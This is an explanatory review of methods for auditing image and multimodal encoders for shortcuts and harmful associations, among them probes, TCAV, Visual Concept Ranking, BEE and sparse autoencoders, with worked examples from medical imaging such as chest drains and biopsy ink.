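# Auditing vision and multimodal encoders for spurious and hazardous concepts

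## Image encoders, concepts and shortcuts

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into an embedding, a fixed-length list of typically several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Many systems in medicine, driving and content moderation take embeddings as input instead of pixels. For example, a hospital's disease detector may be little more than a small classifier that turns a radiograph's embedding into a probability. Auditing an encoder means finding out which properties of pictures its embeddings carry, and whether the systems that depend on it rely on properties they should not use. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) recount that disease detectors have relied on the tubes doctors use to treat the disease and on the model of the scanner. Age, sex and race raise harder problems because some of them are also relevant to disease.

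### How CLIP works, and why its flaws travel

Embeddings are useful because similar inputs tend to have embeddings that are close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings treated as arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An image-text encoder is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, whose embeddings share the same space, so the embedding of a photograph of a dog should be close to that of the words "a photo of a dog".

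CLIP is the best-known family of this kind. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, the program computes the similarity of every image to every text. This gives N² values, of which N belong to genuine pairs. The program then adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the genuine pairs and lower that of the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step involved about 1.07 billion pairings.

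Let s(i, j) be the similarity between image i and text j, multiplied by a scaling factor that the program also learns. The loss for image i is then

−log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ]

which is small only when the image's own text scores well above every other text in the batch. A mirror-image term compares each text with all the images, and the total loss averages the two.

Any visual detail that helps pick out the right text lowers the loss, because nothing in that formula refers to objects. A logo or a watermark can help as much as an animal can.

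There are two common ways to build a classifier on a trained encoder. The first is to write a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a crane", and choose the class whose text embedding is closest to the image's. This needs no further training, and Radford and colleagues used it to reach 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes. Skipping further training removes one way for the model to pick up a dataset's quirks, but they cautioned that a correlation present in both the original web data and the new task can still mislead it. The second way is to freeze the encoder and fit a linear classifier to its embeddings, using labelled examples. They did this for 27 datasets, including German traffic signs and lymph-node tumours, so the same encoder can be used in both a road-sign reader and a cancer detector.

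Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, showed how a classifier can inherit a flaw from a shared encoder. They took PubMedCLIP, a CLIP-type encoder for medical images, and trained a classifier on its embeddings to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the COVID and non-COVID classes. It made no errors on images from one source, a large archive with no COVID cases, but on the more varied second source it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID. When the researchers traced why PubMedCLIP treated two COVID images as similar, they found text-like annotations that appeared on both. The encoder had this flaw before anyone trained a COVID classifier on it, so other classifiers built on it could pick up the same flaw.

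The damage from such a flaw depends on the task. Sensitivity to text is harmless if text is spread evenly over the classes. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a CLIP-based classifier on images of eight kinds of truck, in which garbage trucks often carry a logo. Its accuracy dropped from 85.0% to 80.5% when they pasted a logo onto every image.

A classifier can also learn a shortcut during its own training rather than inherit it from the encoder. In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) examined a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. It recognised the peafowl in all 1,000 computer-generated pictures of one. When firemen were added to the scene, it recognised the peafowl in only 5.3% of the pictures and labelled 93.4% "fire truck". An auditor who finds a fault in a finished system therefore still has to find out which part it came from.

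### Concepts, shortcuts and proxies

A concept here is a property of images, such as "chest drain" or "looks elderly", that a person can name or recognise and that corresponds to a pattern in the encoder's activations. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes to produce the embedding. Most concepts are harmless.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid connection to the task. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which used it for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail when conditions change. In its toy example, a network was trained to sort stars from moons. The stars in the training images were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout,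 but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned position. A rule based on shape would have fitted the training data equally well, as would one based on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Test images with the old layout cannot distinguish these rules, so a good benchmark score is little evidence that a network has avoided shortcuts.

Doctors treat a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air trapped around it, by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The link between drain and disease is therefore causal. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, due to chance or a third factor, so this correlation does not qualify. The drain is still the wrong feature for detecting pneumothorax, because it is evidence of treatment and the patients who need the software have not yet been diagnosed. Whether a classifier should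 rely on drains also depends on its task. CheXpert, a widely used scheme for labelling chest X-rays, has a category for support devices such as tubes and lines, and a classifier for that category should detect drains, so it is not a fault for an encoder to represent them well.

Researchers mostly settle such cases without the causal definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed the literature and found very few papers that relied on it. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it would not hold on new data, because a human would not use it, or because using it would do social or ethical harm. All four objections apply to the drain. The first three mostly don't apply to age, since it is relevant to many diseases, the association often holds elsewhere, and doctors use it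 every day. But a system that relies on age may still serve some patients badly.

A demographic proxy is an image feature that carries information about age, sex, race or another group trait and can influence the model's output. Visible signs of age are one example. A proxy may or may not be a shortcut. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, point out that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a model that ignored these traits might diagnose less well. However, a model that relies on them can do worse on atypical patients, such as men with breast cancer. The same model can use age both as a biological signal and as a shortcut, so Brown and colleagues treat the effect of age as the sum of a biological part and a shortcut part.

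Hazardous concepts can be harmful visual categories, such as violence or sexual content, or harmful associations, such as placing photographs of one ethnic group unusually close to the word "criminal". A moderation system has to recognise the harmful categories, so finding them in its encoder is reassuring. A harmful association is a reason not to deploy the model, even if the association were accurate on every test set.

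### An invented example

In a hypothetical test, a hospital runs a pneumothorax detector on 1,000 radiographs, 500 of which show a pneumothorax. A drain is visible in 400 of those 500 and in 25 of the 500 without a pneumothorax, for example because the tube was there to remove fluid. Suppose the detector outputs "pneumothorax" whenever it detects a drain and "clear" otherwise.

| Group | Radiographs | Detector's answer | Correct | Accuracy |
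|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 400 | Pneumothorax | 400 | 100% |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 100 | Clear | 0 | 0% |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 25 | Pneumothorax | 0 | 0% |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 475 | Clear | 475 | 100% |

Overall it gets 875 of 1,000 right, or 87.5%. It also misses every sick patient who has not yet had treatment.

Worst-group accuracy makes this visible. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) forms one group for each combination of label and suspect attribute, computes accuracy in each, and reports the lowest. In the table, the lowest is 0%, which occurs in two groups. This measure can reverse a ranking based on overall accuracy. A detector that scored 85% in every group would have lower overall accuracy than the drain detector, but its worst-group accuracy would be 85 points higher. Real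 gaps are less extreme but still large. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs that Sagawa and colleagues pasted onto matching or mismatched backgrounds, a standard network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group.

Worst-group accuracy can reveal a reliance on drains only if someone already suspects it and has labelled which images show drains. The groups that matter are also often tiny. In a group of 25 radiographs, a single image changes the score by four percentage points.

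### Encoded, used, wrongly used

An audit has to determine whether the encoder represents the concept, whether the system uses it, and whether that use is wrong. Evidence about one of these questions is weak evidence about the next.

An encoder encodes a concept if someone can tell from the embedding whether the concept is present. The standard tool is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding and converts it to a probability. To probe for drains, an auditor labels radiographs as showing a drain or not, fits the probe's weights on some of them, and tests the probe on the rest. The encoder stays frozen. Radford and colleagues preferred linear classifiers for judging encoders because a more flexible method can make up for what the embedding lacks.

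A probe's accuracy means little on its own. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method in language research, describes useful comparisons, such as probing an untrained network or training the probe on random labels to see how much it can memorise. In the invented hospital, 575 of the 1,000 radiographs have no drain, so a probe that always answered "no drain" would score 57.5%. A probe that detected only the pneumothorax, and nothing about drains, would score 87.5%, because the pneumothorax and the drain are both present or both absent in 875 cases. The auditor therefore has to test the probe only on patients with a pneumothorax, since the disease can't help it predict the drain when every patient has the disease.

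A probe's failure to find a concept is also ambiguous. Cajas and colleagues did not find race in chest X-ray embeddings with their probes, and they suggest that the encoders store it in a form no linear probe can read. But in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did find it with linear probes. Sample size may be the simpler explanation, since Cajas and colleagues had at most 2,000 images per dataset and Kim and colleagues had more than 180,000.

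A system uses a concept if changing the concept changes the output. Use depends on both the encoder and the classifier, since the encoder alone makes no diagnosis and an embedding may well hold information that no later step uses. Kim and colleagues measured how much classifiers depend on the information in embeddings. They took embeddings of chest X-rays from six encoders, subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a given patient characteristic, retrained the classifiers for ten findings, and recorded the loss in AUC. (AUC is the probability that a random image with the finding scores above a random image without it; 0.5 is chance.) Probes predicted the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.942, but removing sex lowered the classifiers' AUC by less than 0.001. Probes predicted heart failure less well, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the classifiers' AUC by 0.018, the most of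 all 24 characteristics. Age was easy to predict, and removing it also caused a relatively large loss.

That is good evidence that whether information is encoded is a poor guide to whether a classifier uses it, with two qualifications. First, the subtraction was linear, and a small neural network could still recover sex from what remained. Second, Kim and colleagues retrained the classifiers after the subtraction, so a near-zero loss in performance shows that a classifier can work without the information, but the original classifier may still have used it.

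Brown and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They compared models that detected fluid around the lungs and encoded age about equally well. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age when the training data were balanced by age, and by 47% when the data exaggerated the link between age and disease.

Measurements on the embeddings alone cannot show whether a classifier is wrong to use a concept. Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, becomes more common with age, and both ageing and glaucoma alter the optic disc at the back of the eye. If removing age from an encoder's embeddings makes a glaucoma classifier worse, the classifier may have been treating old-looking eyes as diseased, or the signs of glaucoma may partly resemble those of age, so that the removal also took out some information about the disease. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma,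 2026) distinguishes these explanations by pairing each diseased eye with a healthy eye from a patient of nearly the same age, so that age no longer predicts the diagnosis, and repeating the removal. On PAPILA, a small glaucoma dataset, removing age and sex lowered AUC by between 0.032 and 0.090 across three encoders. Among 79 matched pairs, the drop was no longer detectable. Sharma concludes that age was a shortcut there, which is plausible, though a small overlap could go undetected with only 79 pairs.

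Even designing that test required a doctor's knowledge that age and glaucoma affect the same part of the eye. Judging the result also requires knowing the clinic's population and who will read the score. PAPILA's healthy volunteers were younger than its patients. A clinic's population may not have this age gap, and a classifier that relies on it will flag healthy older people. If the clinic's population did have the same gap, whether relying on age is a problem would depend on who reads the score. An ophthalmologist who already considers the patient's age would be counting it twice.

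## Testing for a concept named in advance

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a widely used method for testing whether a network's output depends on a given concept. For example, it can test whether a pneumothorax detector's output depends on chest drains, which a linear probe can't show. The auditor defines the concept by supplying pictures of it, and the network doesn't need to be retrained.

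### TCAV step by step

The auditor first collects a set of pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures. The sets can be small. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from an image search. The auditor then chooses a layer of the network, runs both sets through it and fits a linear classifier, or linear probe, to separate their activations. The concept activation vector, v, is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1. It is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept.

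The third step brings in the class, here pneumothorax. For each radiograph x of that class, let a be its activations at the chosen layer and h(a) the network's score for "pneumothorax", before the network converts it to a probability. The directional derivative measures how the score responds to a very small step from a in the direction v:

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class with a positive derivative:

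TCAV = (images in the class with S(x) > 0) / (all images in the class)

An invented example uses a layer with only two activations, a drain vector v = (0.8, 0.6) and five radiographs that show a pneumothorax.

| Radiograph | Gradient | S(x) | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.2 | Yes |
| B | (1, −1) | 0.2 | Yes |
| C | (−1, 3) | 1.0 | Yes |
| D | (0.5, −1) | −0.2 | No |
| E | (3, 0) | 2.4 | Yes |

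The TCAV score is 4/5, or 0.8. Only the signs matter, so B counts as much as E, and the score would still be 0.8 if every gradient were a thousand times smaller. A high score means that the concept pushes the output in the same direction for most images, but the push may be weak.

The last step is a significance test, because any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues typically refitted the vector 500 times, each time with new random pictures, and tested whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead compared the concept's scores with those of vectors fitted to separate one random set from another. The scores of these random vectors usually average close to 0.5, since a random direction is about as likely to run with the gradient as against it.

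*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that adding more random images to each fit reduced the variance of the TCAV score at first, but that the variance then often levelled off. It suggests that this happens because some images are borderline, so a tiny change in the vector can flip their sign. In the table, B and D are borderline. Turning v by about eleven degrees flips B in one direction and D in the other, which moves the score to 0.6 or 1.0.

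Another problem is specific to classifiers built on frozen encoders. If everything after the chosen layer is linear, the gradient is the same for every image. All the derivatives then have the same sign, and the TCAV score of a single vector is exactly 0 or 1, as Nicolson and colleagues point out. This happens, for example, when a hospital puts a linear classifier on an encoder's embeddings. The hospital's auditor can apply TCAV to an earlier layer, inside the encoder, or measure the size of the derivative instead of counting signs.

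### What TCAV found, and where it misleads

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two standard image classifiers. It found the expected links between stripes and zebras and between red and fire engines. It also linked the concept "female" to aprons, although sex was never one of the classifiers' labels. The significance test was useful at one layer, where it rejected a high score linking "dotted" to zebras.

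Nobody knew the right answers for those networks, so Kim and colleagues also built a case in which they could check TCAV's results. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often a random word replaced the correct caption. They then tested the networks' accuracy on photographs without captions. For cabs, the networks were accurate without captions, and TCAV scored the picture above the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and so did TCAV's score for the picture. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an output, were much less informative. Fifty crowdworkers shown these maps picked the more important cue only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

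A less controlled test, on a network that graded the eye disease diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4, pointed to a specific error. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted wanted the network to give this type of aneurysm less weight.

However, the significance test changes the random pictures but keeps the same concept pictures, so it can't detect whether the concept pictures have something else in common. Nicolson and colleagues demonstrated this with computer-drawn shapes. In one dataset, triangles could be any colour, but only triangles could be red. A network trained on it had to recognise striped triangles, for which colour is irrelevant. TCAV still gave "red" a high score, because the vector for red also pointed partly towards triangles. The network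 classified every striped triangle in the test set correctly, so it is unlikely to have relied on red, despite the high score.

A "drain" vector could pick up pneumothorax in the same way, and the detector is supposed to respond to pneumothorax. As with a probe, taking both sets of pictures from patients with pneumothorax would reduce the problem.

Tests on different layers can also give contradictory results. Nicolson and colleagues tested 16 concepts on six ImageNet classes. For 14% of the scores, the concept appeared to raise the class score in some layers and lower it in others, with at least a quarter of the layers in the minority. They then trained a melanoma classifier and tested it for reliance on rulers, which appear in some photographs of skin lesions. The test on one layer suggested that a ruler made "melanoma" more likely, while the test on another suggested the opposite. The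 vectors from the two layers were almost equally good at recognising rulers, so there was no obvious reason to trust one over the other.

The classifiers behind the vectors for medical concepts in that study did worse, with only 50–65% accuracy when random pictures were the comparison set. Using lesions that lacked the concept instead raised accuracy to 60–75%, but the vectors for opposites, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then unusually similar, perhaps because they shared a comparison set. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of TCAV scores was interpretable. An auditor should therefore check how well a vector recognises its concept, and which other vectors it resembles, before interpreting its TCAV score.

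### Visual Concept Ranking: thousands of words at once

TCAV requires a set of pictures for each suspected concept, which limits it to a short list. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. Large multimodal models take images and text and reply in text, so a user can show one a photograph and ask whether a lesion is benign or malignant. Visual Concept Ranking (VCR) uses a separate CLIP-type encoder to label the photographs, then tests the multimodal model's sensitivity to each label.

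The auditor supplies a few hundred unlabelled images and a list of words. Janizek and colleagues used lists of up to 20,000 common English words, with dermatology terms added. For each image and word, the CLIP-type encoder computes a cosine similarity, a rough measure of how well the word fits the image. A linear regression then predicts each word's similarities from the multimodal model's own activations. The regression weights, scaled to length 1, are the word's concept activation vector.

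The importance of word k is the average directional derivative over the N images:

ψₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇T(aᵢ) · vₖ

Here T is the log-probability that the model assigns to the answer "malignant", adjusted for the answer's length. The method averages the effects instead of counting their signs, so strong effects count for more than weak ones. To test significance, the program repeats the procedure on resampled sets of images and checks whether the average differs from zero. It divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of words, which gives 0.0000025 for 20,000 words. Going from 500 to 20,000 words added about eight seconds to a run of 60 to 90 seconds on one graphics card.

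A simpler approach is to check which word labels correlate with the model's answers. MA-MONET, an earlier method for auditing dermatology models, does this. It works on commercial models whose internals are hidden, while VCR doesn't because it needs gradients. But correlation can mislead when the audit images contain a pattern that the model doesn't use. Janizek and colleagues tested an extreme case with simple drawings. During training, one feature correlated with the "negative" label, so the model learned to treat it as evidence against "positive". In the audit images, the same feature mostly appeared with "positive". Across 60 trained models, VCR got the direction of the feature's effect right 92% of the time, compared with 18% for the correlation method. When the audit images resembled the training images, the correlation method did slightly better than VCR.

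VCR also failed on position. In a larger set of experiments, its scores tracked the measured effects well for six of eight feature pairs, such as red versus green, but not for left versus right or top versus bottom.

The results for two of the six successful pairs probably look better than they should. Janizek and colleagues had expected the words "empty", "filled", "striped" and "solid" to matter, but these did not come out as significant. They instead used words from the top of the ranking, "loops" and "spots" for the first pair and "bars" and "cube" for the second. They could tell these were the right features because they had drawn the pictures, an advantage that an auditor of a real model doesn't have.

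### Ink, faces and wires

The main application was skin cancer. Janizek and colleagues started from an earlier finding that adding worked examples to a commercial model's prompt improved its performance on darker skin and worsened it on lighter skin. They found an open model, OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct, with the same pattern, and ran VCR on it using images of light and dark skin, with and without examples in the prompt.

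In three of the four conditions, the words that most increased the "malignant" score included "tattoo", "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) or both. The exception was lighter skin with examples in the prompt. The photographs that best matched these words showed blue or purple ink rather than tattoos or bleeds. Dermatologists use such ink to mark a lesion for biopsy, so, like a chest drain, it is evidence of what a doctor has already done.

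To test this prediction from VCR, Janizek and colleagues generated pictures of plain skin, added four purple dots to each and measured the change in the model's output. On darker skin, the dots raised the "malignant" score with or without examples in the prompt. On lighter skin, they did so only without examples, as predicted. This is strong evidence that the model responds to ink, but weaker evidence that ink explains the change in performance. Showing that would require, for instance, removing the ink from real photographs and measuring accuracy again.

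A larger model, OpenFlamingo-4B, gave lower "malignant" scores to images that matched "collar", "neck", "teeth" and "hair". The best matches for the first three showed faces and necks, and those for "hair" showed scalps. Generated pictures of faces and scalps also got lower scores than generated pictures of plain skin. Janizek and colleagues reasonably worry that such a model could miss cancers on the head. However, the generated skin contained no lesions, so the experiment measured the effect of the background, not how many cancers the model would miss.

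They also asked OpenFlamingo-4B to separate normal from abnormal chest radiographs, using 200 of each. One of the top words for "abnormal" was "wiring", and the images that matched it best showed pacemaker wires, heart-monitor leads and other devices. They did not add or remove wires to test whether the model relies on them, so this remains a well-founded suspicion.

In nearly all these cases the word only hinted at the concept, and someone had to look at the pictures to identify it. Some words are hard to interpret even with the pictures. When the researchers asked an even larger model to tell fish from golf balls, the top words for golf balls included "putting" and "dotted", but also "acura", a make of car. Those for fish included "freshwater" and "carp", but also "syndicate".

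### BEE: reading a classifier's weights

Păduraru and colleagues used a method called BEE to find the fire-truck shortcut, in which firemen made a classifier overlook a peafowl. BEE applies to a linear classifier on top of an image-text encoder. The classifier scores class k by taking the dot product of the image's embedding and a weight vector wₖ, so the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding is wₖ for every image. If M(c) is the encoder's embedding of a word or phrase c, then wₖ · M(c) is TCAV's directional derivative, up to scaling, with the phrase's embedding in place of a vector fitted to images.

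BEE starts each class's weights at the embedding of the class name, such as "fire truck", and then trains the classifier on labelled images. Training moves the weights towards whatever helps to identify the class, which may include firemen. To find such cases, BEE scores each phrase by

s(k, c) = wₖ · M(c) − minⱼ wⱼ · M(c)

where the second term is the phrase's lowest similarity to any class. A phrase that is equally close to every class scores zero. For ImageNet's "crossword" class, "man reading a newspaper" scored 0.290 and "crochet squares" 0.283. BEE sorts the scores and keeps those above the point where the curve bends most.

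BEE uses the weights, so it does not require examples of the classifier making mistakes. If every fireman in the training and validation images stood next to a fire truck, a method that relies on patterns in errors would find nothing.

A captioning model describes the dataset's images, and a keyword extractor picks candidate phrases from the captions. BEE then removes words that belong to a class, because a resemblance between the weights of a bird class and "pelican" is not a fault. It first asks a language model to delete any mention of the classes from each phrase, so that "bird sitting on a boat" becomes "boat". BEE discards the reply if it contains words that were not in the original phrase. It then uses WordNet, a dictionary that records which things are kinds of other things, to delete broader and narrower terms for the class. For ImageNet, Păduraru and colleagues used WordNet alone,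 which left 368,170 candidates.

This filter determines what counts as a shortcut, but its WordNet rule is crude. A wing is a part of a bird, not a kind of bird, so the rule would leave "wing" on the list of suspected shortcuts. Păduraru and colleagues saw no sign that such mistakes were widespread, but someone still needs to check the list for them.

To check BEE's ImageNet findings, they generated 1,000 pictures for each prompt and inspected them by hand. Besides the firemen, they tested two other phrases:

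- Adding shrimp and pasta to pictures of a Bernese mountain dog cut the classifier's accuracy from 99.8% to 10.6%. It answered "American lobster" for 37.2% of them.
- Adding a man reading a newspaper to pictures of a Mexican hairless dog cut accuracy from 47.5% to 0.9%, and 36.6% of the answers were "crossword".

Each phrase sometimes led the classifier to predict the class that BEE had linked to it, which never happened without the phrase. But in each case more than half of the answers were neither the dog nor that class, and some of the lost accuracy may come from the pictures being busier. The peafowl result is clearer, because almost all of the errors were "fire truck". It also held up in a small test with a different image generator, where the classifier got 10 of 20 pictures with firemen wrong and every error was "fire truck".

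Păduraru and colleagues ran the same pictures through many other networks trained on ImageNet and found that the shortcuts carried over, but the size of the effect varied widely. AlexNet, an early network, recognised the peafowl in 4.6% of the pictures that included firemen, while one large vision transformer recognised it in 99.7%. Two published versions of ResNet-50, with the same architecture but different weights, scored 30.1% and 80.1%. A shortcut that BEE finds in one classifier is a good reason to test others trained on the same data, but they won't necessarily share it.

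### Concepts without a word

TCAV, VCR and BEE can find only the concepts on their lists. With TCAV, a person has to think of the concept. VCR's list is long but contains mostly common words. BEE's list depends on what appears in the captioning model's output, and Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that captions leave out details.

A word on the list is also useless if the labelling model can't recognise what it describes. If the CLIP-type encoder in VCR can't distinguish radiographs with a drain from those without, its similarities for "drain" will be noise, and so will the vector that the regression fits to them. The ranking then wouldn't reveal a reliance on drains, even if the multimodal model relied on them heavily. BEE has the same weakness, because the embedding of "drain" has to lie close to those of pictures that show one. Păduraru and colleagues add that fine pixel-level detail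 may not survive in the encoder's embeddings. A classifier built on those embeddings couldn't use such detail either, but a network trained directly on the pixels could.

The list does not always need the exact word for a shortcut. VCR found biopsy ink through "tattoo" and pacemaker leads through "wiring", because the list had words for things that look similar and a person then checked the pictures. The test is most likely to miss shortcuts that look like nothing on the list. For example, a scanner's characteristic noise could predict disease if a hospital used that scanner mainly for its sickest patients, but no everyday word describes the noise and a caption is unlikely to mention it.

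## Finding concepts nobody has named

An auditor who has no words or pictures for a shortcut can start from the network instead. Unsupervised methods break down the network's parts or outputs, such as weights, activations or heatmaps, into recurring patterns, which a person or program then names. This could reveal a scanner's noise before anyone suspects it. But most of the patterns are harmless, so the auditor also needs a way to pick out the few worth checking.

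### Early methods: heatmaps and crops

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). For every picture of a class, SpRAy computes a heatmap using layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the classifier's output score among the picture's pixels. It then measures the similarity of each pair of heatmaps and clusters those that look alike. Each cluster should correspond to one way in which the classifier recognises the class.

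Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered one classifier's heatmaps for the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs, and found four clusters. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding scenery. The other two highlighted a tag naming the photograph's source, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. Cutting it out lowered the "horse" score considerably, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

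The researchers had already spotted the tag on individual heatmaps, but SpRAy also found a shortcut they had missed when looking through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. A neural network fine-tuned on the same photographs recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the pictures square, which was usually plain blue in aeroplane pictures.

Heatmaps show where the evidence is in an image but don't identify it. SpRAy clusters heatmaps, so it is well suited to finding a tag that always sits in the same corner, because the heatmaps for those images resemble each other. A colour cast over the whole picture is less likely to form a cluster.

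*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) introduced ACE, which cuts the pictures of one class into segments, runs each segment through the network, clusters the activations and scores each cluster with TCAV. Each segment can belong to only one cluster, even if it shows both a saw blade and a tree trunk.

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, removed this restriction by using matrix factorisation. CRAFT takes random crops of pictures that the network assigns to one class, including pictures it gets wrong, and stacks their activations in a matrix A with one row per crop. It then looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries such that

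A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a concept's direction in activation space, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. A crop can therefore be part saw blade and part tree trunk. To interpret a concept, a person looks at the crops that contain the most of it. If these crops have nothing obvious in common, CRAFT takes the top 10% of them and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged several concepts into one.

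In one example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". CRAFT traced the answer mainly to two concepts that looked like dirt and ski trousers. People who shovel snow often wear ski trousers, so the mistake makes sense. But CRAFT describes one class at a time using a short list of concepts, and an encoder used by many systems may hold thousands of concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

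A sparse autoencoder (SAE) builds a much longer list. It rewrites an activation x as

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ + b + ε

where each vᵢ is a direction in a learned dictionary, aᵢ is the amount of that direction in this image, b is a constant offset, and ε is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. A direction together with its amounts is called an SAE feature. The dictionary has many more directions than x has entries, but for any one image almost all the amounts are zero.

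This design helps because single neurons are hard to interpret. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, possibly because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A large dictionary has room for a separate direction for each concept. Most amounts must be zero because the method assumes that any one picture shows only a few concepts.

An SAE is a small network in which one set of weights computes the amounts from x and another holds the directions. Training adjusts both to make ε small across a large collection of images. To keep the amounts sparse, the designer can add a penalty on their total size or use the simpler top-k rule, which keeps the k largest amounts and sets the rest to zero. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 30,000 features and k = 64 on several CLIP models, so each image could use at most about 0.2% of the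 features.

Sparsity affects which directions the dictionary learns. Suppose an activation has only two entries and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) equals 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), but it also equals 5 × (0.6, 0.8). With k = 1, only the second version is allowed. If many images have activations along (0.6, 0.8), training will tend to put a direction there.

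This process uses no labels or words, so an SAE can learn a feature for a scanner's noise if the noise affects the activations and appears in enough of the training images. Anything left in ε is missing from the dictionary. SAE features also may not be real concepts, even when their top images look alike.

### Putting names to features

People usually interpret a feature by looking at the images that activate it most, but nobody can do that for 30,000 features. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) automated this step in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. SemanticLens collects the top images for a feature or neuron, crops them to the part that activates it, and embeds the crops with a separate CLIP-type encoder. It then averages the embeddings, which dilutes incidental background content in individual images. On ImageNet, the average stabilized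 after about 30 images.

Let m be this average and t the embedding of a candidate label. The label's score is

s(t) = cos(m, t) − cos(m, t₀)

where t₀ is the embedding of an empty prompt. The subtraction corrects for similarity that any text would have. The feature gets the label with the highest score. If no label beats the empty prompt, it stays unlabelled.

A second measure, clarity, is the average cosine similarity between pairs of a feature's top images. A feature with high clarity and no label is especially interesting to an auditor, because its images share something that was not on the list of words.

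In a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues found several neurons that mattered for the class "ox" but matched none of the expected labels. The images that activated these neurons most strongly showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. This is because many of the training photographs show farmers ploughing with oxen or have palm trees in the background.

To see how much these concepts mattered, the researchers generated pictures with a person, a palm tree or a cart but no ox. The network's "ox" score separated real oxen from pictures with any one of these with an AUC above 0.98, so each had little effect alone. When a picture contained all three, the AUC fell to 0.91 and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half the pictures, so testing the concepts only one at a time would have understated the problem.

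The audit also covered 26 other classes, and in each, some of the important neurons represented background or spurious concepts, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". This is weaker evidence than the ox experiment, because a background concept can contribute to a score while rarely changing the answer.

### From a dictionary to a list of suspects

Labels say what a feature represents, not whether the model uses it. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues combined SAE features with attribution, an estimate of how much each feature contributed to a particular output. They applied the SAE to the activation from which CLIP computes its image embedding. The output y was the cosine similarity between that embedding and the embedding of a class name. The attribution of feature j is

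Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ

A feature's attribution is its amount aⱼ multiplied by the derivative of the output y with respect to aⱼ. It estimates how far y would fall if aⱼ were zero. TCAV uses the same kind of derivative, but multiplying by aⱼ means that a feature absent from the picture has an attribution of zero. One backward pass gives the attributions of all the features.

A simpler method, the Logit Lens, just compares the feature's direction with the class name. It gives the same answer for every image, which can mislead. Leaving out a positive scaling factor and assuming that one bias term in CLIP is small, the attribution is

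Rⱼ ∝ aⱼ · [cos(vⱼ, t) − y · cos(vⱼ, x)]

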